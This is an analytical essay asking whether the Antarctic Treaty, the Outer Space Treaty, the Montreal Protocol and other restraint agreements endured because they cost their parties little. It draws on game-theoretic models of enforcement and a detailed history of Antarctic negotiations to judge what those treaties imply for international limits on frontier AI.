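# Did lasting international restraint agreements last because they cost little, and what does that imply for frontier AI?

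## What is the claim that lasting agreements lasted because they cost little?

Sceptics can argue that lasting international restraint agreements lasted because they cost the parties very little, and that an agreement to hold back frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work to build stronger ones) would cost a great deal. This is a reply to people who want states to limit AI and cite past agreements as precedents. Governments have promised one another not to do things they are able to do, such as building military bases on a continent, putting nuclear weapons in orbit and making certain chemicals, and some of these promises have held for decades. Quartz reported that Verity Harding of the AI company DeepMind offered the Outer Space Treaty as a roadmap for AI, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds up the Montreal Protocol as a case of cooperation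 that worked.

The reply is older than AI policy. In 1992 the strategist Colin Gray described an "arms control paradox", which Bauer, writing on conventional arms after the Cold War, summarises as the claim that arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". Gray saw hostility as the obstacle. According to the jacket text of his book *House of Cards*, which LibraryCat reproduces, arms agreements merely reflect how friendly or hostile relations between states are. The sceptic's point about AI concerns how much states must give up, which is a different obstacle, since bitter rivals can still agree to leave alone something that neither of them much wants.

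### Three agreements still in force

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It entered into force in 1961 and had 58 parties in January 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). South of 60 degrees south, the treaty forbids military bases, military manoeuvres, nuclear tests and the disposal of radioactive waste. It also freezes seven countries' territorial claims, some of which overlap, without settling them. Parties may inspect one another's activities anywhere on the continent at any time, an arrangement that *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) describes as new in 1959.

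The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October. Article IV (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) bars the parties from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or anywhere else in space. It also bars military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the moon and other celestial bodies. UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties at the start of 2025. Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, which brings the total to 118. The treaty has no specific compliance measures, as NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* notes, and any party may leave on one year's notice.

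The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted an existing industry. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the original terms. Industrialised countries had to freeze their production and use of the five most common chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans), then halve it by 2000. They also had to freeze production of three halons, a related group of chemicals. Developing countries got ten extra years. Later amendments went much further. The protocol now has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that the parties have phased out 99 per cent of them.

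### What a party gives up

All three are restraint regimes, meaning treaties or settled practices by which states refrain from an activity they could carry out. This definition excludes states that lack the capability. Iran became the tenth country able to launch its own satellite when it orbited its first home-built one in 2009, according to NTI, so most parties to the Outer Space Treaty renounced something they could not do. A treaty can therefore have many signatories even if only a handful of them are exercising restraint.

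Forgone value is how much more a party expected, when it signed or stayed in the agreement, to gain from the forbidden activity than from its best permitted alternative. Suppose a government expects a forbidden coolant to earn its industry $100 million a year and the best permitted one to earn $90 million. The forgone value is $10 million a year, regardless of the size of the refrigerator market.

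How much someone gives up by holding back also depends on how much of the benefit they would have received. The research group AI Impacts ran into this difficulty when it looked for valuable technologies that people had passed up. One was geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, with possible benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Nobody has deployed it, but most of the benefit would have gone to the world at large. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts acknowledges that the temptation in its cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, a hundredfold difference in how much restraint the cases show.

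Hindsight is a bad guide to the value a government gave up, because governments decide based on what they believe at the time. Some of the errors of hindsight predictably understate that value. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that states delayed or abandoned, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft, and warned that later observers tend to assume such technologies were never viable and that everyone knew it. Restraint can also make a technology look less valuable. According to AI Impacts, nuclear power plants got cheaper as countries built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970 and costs stopped falling. The fact that nuclear power is now uncompetitive therefore doesn't show that the countries that held back lost nothing, because it is a result of the restraint rather than the reason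 for it.

A worse problem is that the claim can be circular. If the only evidence that a promise cost little is that states kept it, then no case could disprove the claim that such promises last. The evidence about cost has to come from other sources, such as budgets, military plans, industry forecasts and what officials told each other before they signed. In the Antarctic case, Musto reports that Washington pressed for a treaty partly because it feared the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons there. That fear doesn't show how much Antarctica was worth to either side, but it is the right kind of evidence, and it casts some doubt on the idea that everyone always saw the place as useless.

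The date of a state's expectations also matters, because a state with a right to withdraw in effect decides again each year to stay. An activity worth little in 1967 may be worth a lot two decades later, and a regime that survives such a change has passed a harder test than one restricting an activity that stayed worthless.

### Three meanings of "lasted"

An agreement can last in the sense that it is still in force. All three treaties have lasted in this sense, which is the easiest to check but the least informative. For example, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention remained in force throughout.

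A stricter meaning of "lasting" is that the parties still obey the agreement. This is harder to judge because states argue over what obedience requires. When China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-based missile in 2007, the United States protested that the test went against the intent and spirit of the Outer Space Treaty, though Article IV does not ban such missiles. In 2024 Colombia ratified the same treaty while declaring a stretch of the orbit above it to be Colombian. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the objections that followed, including those of the United States and Russia, which both defended the treaty despite agreeing on little else.

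In the strictest sense, an agreement lasts only while it still changes behaviour, meaning that some party would act differently if it vanished. Political scientists call the size of that difference the depth of cooperation. A treaty can be in force, and every party can obey it, without it changing anything. Musto's description of the Antarctic Treaty, that it "froze a demilitarized continent in place", leaves open whether anyone would have militarised the continent otherwise. The Montreal Protocol looks much stronger by this measure, given how much production stopped, but estimating the size of its effect requires a guess about the world without it. UNEP credits the protocol with avoiding roughly 0.5–1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with what it calls an extreme scenario, in which ozone-depleting substances grow by 3–3.5 per cent every year.

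People who cite these treaties in favour of an AI agreement need to show that the treaties lasted in the strictest sense, because an AI agreement that changed nothing would be of no use to them. But they can most easily show that the treaties are still in force.

### The argument in steps

The sceptic's reply can now go into a form that is easier to test.

1. The restraint regimes that lasted asked their parties to give up little.
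2. They lasted for that reason.
3. Restraint on frontier AI would ask states to give up a great deal.
4. So the survival of those regimes is poor evidence that an AI agreement would survive.

A counterexample to the claim that lasting regimes gave up little would be a regime that held for decades even though important parties' own documents show that they expected to gain a lot from the forbidden activity. One clear case would disprove the claim as a universal rule, but the claim could still be true of most regimes. The catalogue in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a natural place to look for such a case. It lists CFCs, but only among the plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

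The claim that low cost made agreements last is harder to test. Even if every lasting agreement cost little, something else might have made them last. Paul Scharre, in a book chapter excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that states hold back because they fear retaliation in kind. Germany, for example, did not use poison gas against enemies who could retaliate with it, but murdered millions of people with it in the camps. Uppsala University (2026), reviewing attempts to verify bans on biological weapons, emphasizes mutual trust at a moment when both sides felt vulnerable. If low-cost agreements collapsed about as often as high-cost ones, that would be evidence against low cost as the cause, but nobody can find this by studying only the agreements that lasted. The list in Finke (2026), *International Agreements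 to Limit Frontier AI*, is more useful for this purpose because it includes the Washington Naval Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which both ended, as well as the Montreal Protocol.

How much states would give up by restraining AI depends partly on the agreement. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each party would undertake not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and AI chips and factories that could lead to it would come under international supervision. Finke discusses a looser agreement that would cap the computing power used to train a model but let AI keep improving through better data and algorithms. Finke nonetheless assumes that the signatories would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth. On the military side,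 another text in the BlueDot Impact collection argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back, and sees no such plateau for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* likewise calls AI's strategic value "continuous, not binary".

This step would be wrong if permitted AI would deliver most of what the forbidden kind promises. It would also be wrong if governments expect the forbidden kind to ruin whoever builds it, because they would then have little to give up. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that a machine that does its own creator far more harm than good is not worth making, and that no deep economic force pushes anyone to make it.

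The final step rests on the idea of a reference class, the set of past cases from which one judges how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. A little arithmetic shows why cheap cases make a poor one here. Let H be the hypothesis that states can keep a promise that costs them a great deal. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H after seeing three treaties last are

odds before × P(all three last, if H is true) ÷ P(all three last, if H is false).

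Let H be the hypothesis that states can keep agreements that require them to give up a lot. Suppose the three treaties required states to give up little, and that such treaties last nine times in ten whether or not H is true. The probability that all three last is then 0.9³ = 0.729 in both cases, so their survival doesn't change the odds of H. Now suppose the treaties required states to give up a lot, and that such treaties last nine times in ten if H is true and three times in ten if it is false. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 0.729 ÷ 0.027, or 27, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 for H would end with odds of nearly 7 to 1.

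The figures are invented, and even if we accept them, 27 is too high. The calculation counts the treaties as three separate tests, but Musto shows that the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty adopted the Antarctic bans in nearly identical language. It also leaves out that people picked these examples because they lasted. The direction of the result still holds. How much we can learn about costly promises from the three treaties depends on how costly the treaties were.

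This could fail even if everything before it were true. Perhaps some skills in making agreements carry over from those that cost little to those that cost a lot, such as knowing how to design inspections or how to let a worried party leave without causing the agreement to collapse. The old treaties are a fair reference class for such questions. For example, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, which falls at the 28th percentile of 86 existing agreements. That comparison is informative largely regardless of what those agreements cost.

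The argument also doesn't imply that restraint on AI must fail. Some people do hold that view. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has argued that AI agents able to replace human workers are inevitable because of their "immense utility". The Cosmos Institute quotes Mechanize's post in order to dispute it. The argument in steps has a much weaker conclusion. In the arithmetic above, someone who starts with odds of one to four and learns that the three treaties required little sacrifice still has odds of one to four. They would need other evidence to move in either direction, such as whether restraints that required large sacrifices held or collapsed.

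## Why would a cheap promise be easier to keep than a costly one?

No world government makes states keep their treaties, so a treaty lasts only while the parties that matter expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. A state that breaks a promise gains at once and loses later, when the other parties find out and respond. If a state gives up little by keeping a promise, it gains little by breaking it, and even a slow or weak response is enough to deter a breach.

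Game theorists make this precise with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two states choose whether to hold back from some activity. Both do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does best by going ahead while the other holds back. Call a state's payoff per period R if both hold back, P if neither does, and T if it breaks the promise alone. The temptation to defect is T − R, the extra gain from breaking the promise while the other state keeps it. This temptation usually rises with forgone value, but it can be large even when forgone value is small. For example, a weapon may be worth little to a state whose rival also has it but a great deal to a state that has it alone.

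States care less about later payoffs, so a payoff one period away counts for only a fraction d (the discount factor) of the same payoff today. Suppose a cheat escapes notice for k periods, and the other state then abandons restraint for good. Keeping the promise for ever is worth R ÷ (1 − d). Cheating brings T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

[T × (1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] ÷ (1 − d).

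Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for continuous time.

Suppose each period is one year, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.95, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 5 per cent. For a cheap promise with T = 4, the right-hand side is 1/3. Since 0.95²¹ is about 0.34 and 0.95²² about 0.32, the promise survives even if inspectors take 21 years to catch a breach. For a costly promise with T = 20, the right-hand side is 17/19, or about 0.89, and the promise survives only if they catch a breach within two years. Once T passes 41, even detection after one year is too slow.

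The condition depends only on the ratio of the payoffs, so multiplying R, P and T by ten does not change it. A state that passes up 10 a year instead of 1 can tolerate the same 21 years of undetected cheating, provided it would also lose ten times as much if the agreement collapsed. A cheap promise can be fragile too. If T = 4 and R = 3 as before, but P = 2.9, the parties would lose little if the agreement ended, and it survives only one period of undetected cheating. "Cheap" therefore has to mean cheap compared with what the parties would lose if restraint broke down.

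### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

If this is right, states that can't punish one another should mostly avoid costly promises, and the treaties they do sign should mostly be easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), against a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that states could reach more ambitious treaties by managing problems better as they arose, and that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues accepted the observations but not the conclusion.

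They explained why with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music and suspects that music teachers exaggerate the harm cuts do. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. She can't tell from the number of mistakes whether rehearsals matter unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

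Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance could mean that states keep whatever they promise, or that they promise only what is easy. Compliance rates can therefore mislead, because states mostly sign agreements they already find easy to keep. This is called the selection effect.

In the analogy, musical difficulty stands for depth of cooperation, which is the difference a treaty makes to what states do. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth by comparing the treaty's terms with states' behaviour at the time of signing, or with the trend in the years before, though they admit that both methods are crude. The comparison with behaviour at signing is particularly weak for restraint agreements, because a treaty that stops something before it starts would score zero even if the parties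 had been about to start.

Some of the best illustrations of the selection effect come from the managerial school itself. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions that the whale population crashed because the International Whaling Convention's quotas were too high, even though the parties fully obeyed them. It also cites a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise serious doubt about whether to comply. The United States made more than ten thousand international agreements between 1789 and 1979, and very few of them seem to have tested anyone's willingness to keep an inconvenient promise.

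Downs and colleagues modelled how the depth of a treaty affects the punishment needed to enforce it. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. The treaty cuts both tariffs equally, and a country that catches the other cheating returns to high tariffs for a time. As the cut gets deeper, both countries gain more from the treaty, but the gain from cheating grows faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

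Beyond some depth, a treaty fails because neither side can trust the other to keep it, even if both would gain from it. Real treaties have such a limit too, but the exact figure comes from assumed payoffs, so it doesn't show how far real countries can cut their tariffs.

To deter cheating, a penalty must be at least as large as the cheat's gain, regardless of how much the victim suffered. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the example of a state that could save $20 million by breaking a pollution agreement. Deterring it takes a larger penalty than deterring a state that could save $2 million.

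### American arms agreements since 1945

Downs and colleagues then looked at the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945, including the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. They found little depth in the major agreements of the 1970s. The first SALT agreement with the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. Both sides could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let the number of intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50–70 per cent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between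 the treaty's limits and what each side already planned to do.

Outside arms control, they also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, arguing that producers were already prepared to make most of the cuts.

Three later agreements look much deeper. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles from Europe, the CFE Treaty greatly reduced conventional forces there, and START cut the two sides' strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. None of them provided for enforcement, which is a problem for the theory, and Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements do without it. They also doubt that these three are as deep as they appear, because their depth is measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. They say nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour as a member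 with its behaviour during the war.

This reply is reasonable for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the INF Treaty, which they signed in December 1987, four years before the dissolution. The reply also makes the theory harder to test. If its defenders can always explain away a deep agreement by saying that one party must have changed its mind, then no agreement could count as evidence that states keep costly promises without enforcement.

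### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes think states very often breach agreements without calculating that they would gain from it. The text may be ambiguous, a state may lack the money or officials to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may change in ways the state can't control. They recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They think punishment is expensive and tends to set off rounds of retaliation over minor violations.

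If they are right, the temptation to defect matters less than the formula implies, because a government that breaks a treaty when it can't monitor its own factories isn't responding to temptation. Incapacity should still cause more breaches of treaties that demand large changes than of those that demand small ones, because large changes take more inspectors, money and political effort at home.

Statistics on compliance can't settle whether states generally comply or cheat whenever it suits them. Chayes and Chayes themselves call these beliefs "competing heuristic assumptions" that nobody can verify. Simmons (1998) gives one reason in *Compliance with International Agreements*. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would have to count every occasion on which a state could have broken a rule, and it is far from clear how.

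Downs and colleagues therefore studied breaches. States choose which treaties to sign, but treaties that create a real temptation to cheat should still make up a larger share of broken treaties than of all treaties. Under GATT, the main trade agreement of the postwar decades, the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States limited sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus. These governments were giving domestic industries the protection they demanded, and hardly anyone blamed confusion about the rules. Downs and colleagues also point to the Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties deliberately exceeded its limits on ships. They picked these cases as counterexamples and say they aren't typical, so the cases show that deliberate cheating happens in important treaties, but not how common it is.

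Both sides cite the rules on oil discharges from tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but until 1978 discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The rules then changed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Almost every owner complied, even though the tanks took up cargo space and cost money to install. The managerial school attributes this to how easily an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine.

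Both explanations fit the formula. Visible tanks shortened the time to detection (k), and detention left owners worse off after detection (P). Neither depends on the promise being cheap. The requirement was expensive, yet owners complied with it far better than with the rule it replaced.

### When many states have to agree

Punishment gets harder when there are many parties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled countries that share a natural resource, with no higher authority to enforce a deal. A country that stays outside the agreement still benefits from the cleaner air or larger fish stock that the members make sacrifices to provide.

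A paper published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example of the model with ten identical countries that can each reduce a shared pollutant. If they all act alone, each gets a net benefit of 3,800. If three sign an agreement and maximise their joint benefit, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members. The agreement raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the ten countries get about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

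In this model, the only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut pollution a little less. When there are many members, each departure hurts the others only slightly, so they have no reason to respond strongly. Other versions of the model produce agreements that many countries sign, but when the number of countries is large, they do so only if full cooperation would add very little to what countries would do anyway. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction as agreements that are "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

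The number of countries that can sustain an agreement depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that cooperation can fail among three countries on some problems and succeed among 200 on others. An agreement may also depend on far fewer countries than have joined it. Under the Outer Space Treaty, for example, only the few states able to reach orbit had to trust one another. A long list of signatories is therefore only weak evidence that a restraint agreement is shallow.

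### Agreements that states never reach

Fearon's main argument is about how states bargain over the terms of an agreement, before there is a promise to keep. A government that cares a lot about the future is easier to hold to a promise, because it cares more about losing later cooperation. But it also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it expects to live with them for a long time.

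Fearon models the haggling as a war of attrition, in which two states each wait for the other to accept the worse of two deals. In one example, each side loses five times as much by going without a deal as the gap between the deals, and both discount the future at 10 per cent a year. They take a year on average to agree in the model's least efficient outcome. The same formula gives two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and the wait grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

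This gives a second explanation for the shallow arms agreements of the Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He wanted to wait because he expected the other side to give in first. Fearon argues that if enforcement problems had prevented deep agreements, leaders would have felt trapped and looked for ways to enforce them. Downs and colleagues don't show that they did. Dulles supported a proposal for mutual aerial inspection, but mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the arms race.

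Enforcement still mattered, because governments seldom negotiated seriously over promises they couldn't check. This created a selection effect before any treaty existed. Soviet leaders refused inspections on their territory because they thought the inspectors would spy, and American officials said they couldn't trust an agreement without inspections. Serious talks succeeded in 1963, producing a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. Negotiations on missile numbers became feasible after both sides had satellites that could count launchers.

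Colin Gray's paradox is that arms control is attainable only when nobody needs it. It leads to a similar expectation about which agreements exist, but the obstacle is hostility between states. Payne (2020) explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* that states can agree easily once their relations improve, but by then the agreement has lost most of its importance. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue against new arms talks today. On this account, Russia and China are building up their forces to displace the United States, so they won't accept meaningful limits.

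If hostility is the obstacle, better inspections and stronger penalties won't help. But if the obstacle is temptation and slow detection, even bitter rivals can make costly promises once they can catch and punish cheating. The history of satellites supports the second view, since the two superpowers were still rivals in 1972 and technology had changed what they could agree on. Gray's defenders can answer that the 1972 agreement on missile launchers was unimportant, and the reading by Downs and colleagues supports them. But if reaching an agreement is taken as proof that it didn't matter, Gray's paradox becomes as circular as saying that a promise must have been cheap because states kept it.

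### Costly promises with strong enforcement

In theory, a costly promise can last if the punishment for cheating is severe enough. In the example with T = 20, the only punishment was the end of the agreement, and the promise survived only two periods of undetected cheating. If other states also impose sanctions that lower a proven cheat's payoff by 3 per period, P falls from 1 to −2 and the promise survives five periods. With sanctions of about 31 per period, it survives 21, as many as the cheap promise did. The sanctions in this example have to be enormous, though, and the states that impose them have to be willing to keep them up indefinitely.

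There is some evidence that states write stronger enforcement into treaties that demand more of them, as the theory predicts. Downs compared a set of multilateral environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between their depth and the extent of their enforcement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But this measures what states put into treaties, not whether they kept them. States that badly want to solve a problem might both promise more and accept harsher penalties, even if the penalties made no difference to compliance.

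Trade agreements followed the same pattern over time. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the verdict, and governments used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a verdict stands unless every member rejects it.

The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had only four parties and was unusually strict. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, banned the hunting of seals at sea, which had nearly wiped out the herds. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes how officials of each country could board and seize the others' ships. If the parties couldn't settle a violation, any one of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice, and unrestricted hunting could resume. The treaty also compensated the countries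 that gave up the most. Under a later version, signed in 1957, the Americans and Soviets gave 15 per cent of their annual catch to Canada and Japan. It is therefore hard to say how much of the treaty's success came from the threat of collapse and how much from compensation, which lowered the cost of keeping the promise for the two countries with the most reason to break it.

Governments often don't want strong enforcement, even for agreements they value. Simmons describes research by Downs and Rocke on why GATT's penalties were mild. Each government expected that a powerful domestic industry would one day force it to break the rules, and it didn't want a heavy penalty when that happened. Milder penalties could support only smaller cuts in trade barriers.

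Later punishment cannot enforce some promises. The formula assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate after discovering it. Fearon notes that this fails in many civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the government can weaken its opponents so much that they cannot retaliate. The cheater then never faces P, and caring more about the future makes cheating more attractive. The other side's only protection is to detect the attempt before it succeeds.

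## What did states give up in Antarctica?

American officials planned to claim part of Antarctica even though they thought it was worth very little. In *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, Boggs (1957) sent the council's planners a draft policy two and a half years before twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. According to the draft, the continent had "little or no present economic value" and its strategic significance appeared remote. Yet the draft recommended a formal American claim, with a target date of 1 January 1959, and left only the claim's timing and form open.

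The main reason for the proposed claim was the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had arrived for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of shared research in 1957 and 1958, and had built stations on land that Australia claimed. American officials expected them to stay. Seven countries friendly to the United States had already claimed most of the continent. If the United States claimed the two remaining sectors, all of Antarctica would belong, on paper, to it and its friends. The draft also listed access to natural resources that might prove useful, and the possibility that new knowledge and technology could make the continent much more important.

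A territorial claim in Antarctica is valuable mainly because it keeps a rival out, and a treaty that keeps out everyone's forces achieves much the same thing. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation in 1959, later recalled that missiles based in Antarctica could have reached Australia, New Zealand and the southern parts of Africa and South America. The United States had little use for such a base but good reason to fear a Soviet one. The treaty was therefore a good alternative to a claim, so forgoing a claim meant giving up little.

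The claim also looked unlikely to work. In the studies Boggs enclosed, the State Department warned that a joint arrangement with the seven claimants would probably provoke a Soviet claim and wouldn't make Soviet personnel leave. In January 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still wanted the United States to claim everything it could justify. The State Department answered that this would alienate allies and do nothing to limit Soviet ambitions. Secretary of State Dulles agreed with his department, and in March the United States proposed a treaty conference to eleven other governments.

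### What the signatories gave up

While the Antarctic Treaty is in force, no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a party does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens anyone's claim. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the chance to claim territory but kept any historical rights they had. The seven claimants kept their claims but lost the ability to act as owners, because other parties' scientists may work on the land they claim and inspectors may visit without asking permission.

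Some of the claimants probably gave up more than the superpowers did. Boggs's draft called Argentina and Chile's attitude to their claims "nationalistic and emotional", and both countries worried in 1959 that agreeing to a freeze had been a mistake. Budgets and mining forecasts don't measure this kind of loss. The negotiators kept it small by leaving the claims in place, so no government had to tell its voters it had given away territory.

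Moore (*A 'sort' of self-denial*, 2001) thinks the United States also gave up something important. Many American officials cared more about securing a claim than about scientific cooperation, because they believed the rights their country had earned through its huge expeditions were weakening. But since 1924 the United States had repeatedly said that it made no claims and didn't recognise anyone else's. Moore argues that officials felt trapped by this policy and ended up writing their own indecision into a treaty.

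This is good evidence that officials valued a claim. However, the United States made no claim between 1924 and 1959, although no treaty prevented it. Its governments seem to have expected the trouble a claim would cause with allies to outweigh the gain, so any estimate of the value the country gave up has to subtract that trouble.

The hardest concession for the United States was giving up "peaceful" nuclear explosions in Antarctica. All twelve delegations agreed from the start to ban weapons tests, but they disagreed about peaceful explosions, which some scientists wanted to use for research, mining and digging harbours. The US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop them. When Argentina proposed a ban on every kind of nuclear explosion in October 1959, Phleger objected that it would close off a promising field of science. Musto argues that no country opposed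 the ban more than the United States.

The southern countries feared fallout, and the Argentine congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosions in Antarctica. The Soviet Union shifted its position several times but refused to allow peaceful explosions subject only to consultation. Phleger conceded on 24 November, a week before the signing, to save the treaty.

It is less clear that the United States lost anything by accepting the ban on nuclear explosions. Late in the talks, State Department officials realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in setting off explosions in Antarctica, and Project Plowshare never drew up plans to do so. The delegation had spent weeks defending an option that no part of its government intended to use. Negotiators can easily defend an option their government doesn't value, so hard bargaining is weak evidence that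 a state gave up something valuable. The treaty did allow nuclear power, which American officials were considering for Antarctica, and the United States ran a reactor at its main base there from 1962 to 1972.

### Minerals that nobody had found

The Antarctic Treaty has no rules on mining. *Polar Prospects* (1989), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, says this gap didn't seem important in 1959. The negotiators therefore never had to ask anyone to give up Antarctica's minerals, a small example of the selection effect within a single treaty.

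In 1969 companies began asking governments about prospecting for offshore oil, and their interest grew after oil prices jumped in 1973. In 1977 the consultative parties, the states with a vote under the treaty, agreed to hold off while they worked towards rules. In June 1988, after seven years, 33 countries completed a minerals convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Every member of a new commission, 22 states at the time, would have had to agree to open an area before anyone could explore it. A committee of four claimant states and six others would then have decided on permits by a two-thirds majority. Exploration would also have had to wait for a separate agreement on liability for damage.

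The parties wanted to agree on rules for minerals before anyone made a major discovery. Most of them believed that such a discovery without rules in place could set off a rush that would destroy the whole treaty system. They also expected agreement to be harder after a discovery, because particular countries would then know what they stood to lose.

In 1989, states had little to lose in Antarctica. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that no known mineral deposit there was worth mining. The only large deposits geologists had found were of coal and iron ore, which are plentiful elsewhere and low in value for their bulk. The office expected no mine or oil field for about three decades, if ever.

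It also modelled an oil field in the Ross Sea under deliberately favourable assumptions. The field held 4 billion barrels under 2,500 feet of water. Six floating platforms with 258 production wells would pump up to 700,000 barrels a day, starting between 2030 and 2040. At an annual discount rate of 10 per cent, the field made money only if oil cost about twice its 1988 price. Fields of 1 billion and 250 million barrels needed three to eight times the 1988 price. The model included the cost of several dry wells before the discovery, but left out the cost of most of the geological and seismic research needed beforehand.

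These figures date from the time of the decision, so they are the kind needed to judge the value states gave up. But they don't show that governments expected nothing of value. The same study listed a chance for American companies to exploit Antarctic resources among the four main US interests there, and warned that a very large oil field would attract investors wherever it was.

### From rules for mining to a ban

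Nineteen states signed the minerals convention, and none ratified it. Australia and France refused to sign, citing the environmental harm that mining could do. The convention could not take effect without the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimants, so either refusal was enough to stop it. Australia and France pressed for a complete ban on mining instead.

In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a ban on Antarctic mining would be very hard to achieve, because several states, including the United States, wanted to keep access to minerals. Two years later, in October 1991, the parties adopted the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. Nobody had learned anything in those two years that made Antarctic oil look less valuable. Governments could reverse their policy this quickly partly because they were giving up deposits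 that might not exist. They may also have come to expect more harm from drilling after two oil spills in 1989, one from the Argentine supply ship Bahia Paraiso in Antarctica and a much larger one from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska.

The United States insisted on a way to leave the mining ban. An earlier draft would have let a single consultative party block any change to the ban, even after fifty years. The United States refused to sign on those terms in June 1991, and the other parties accepted a compromise.

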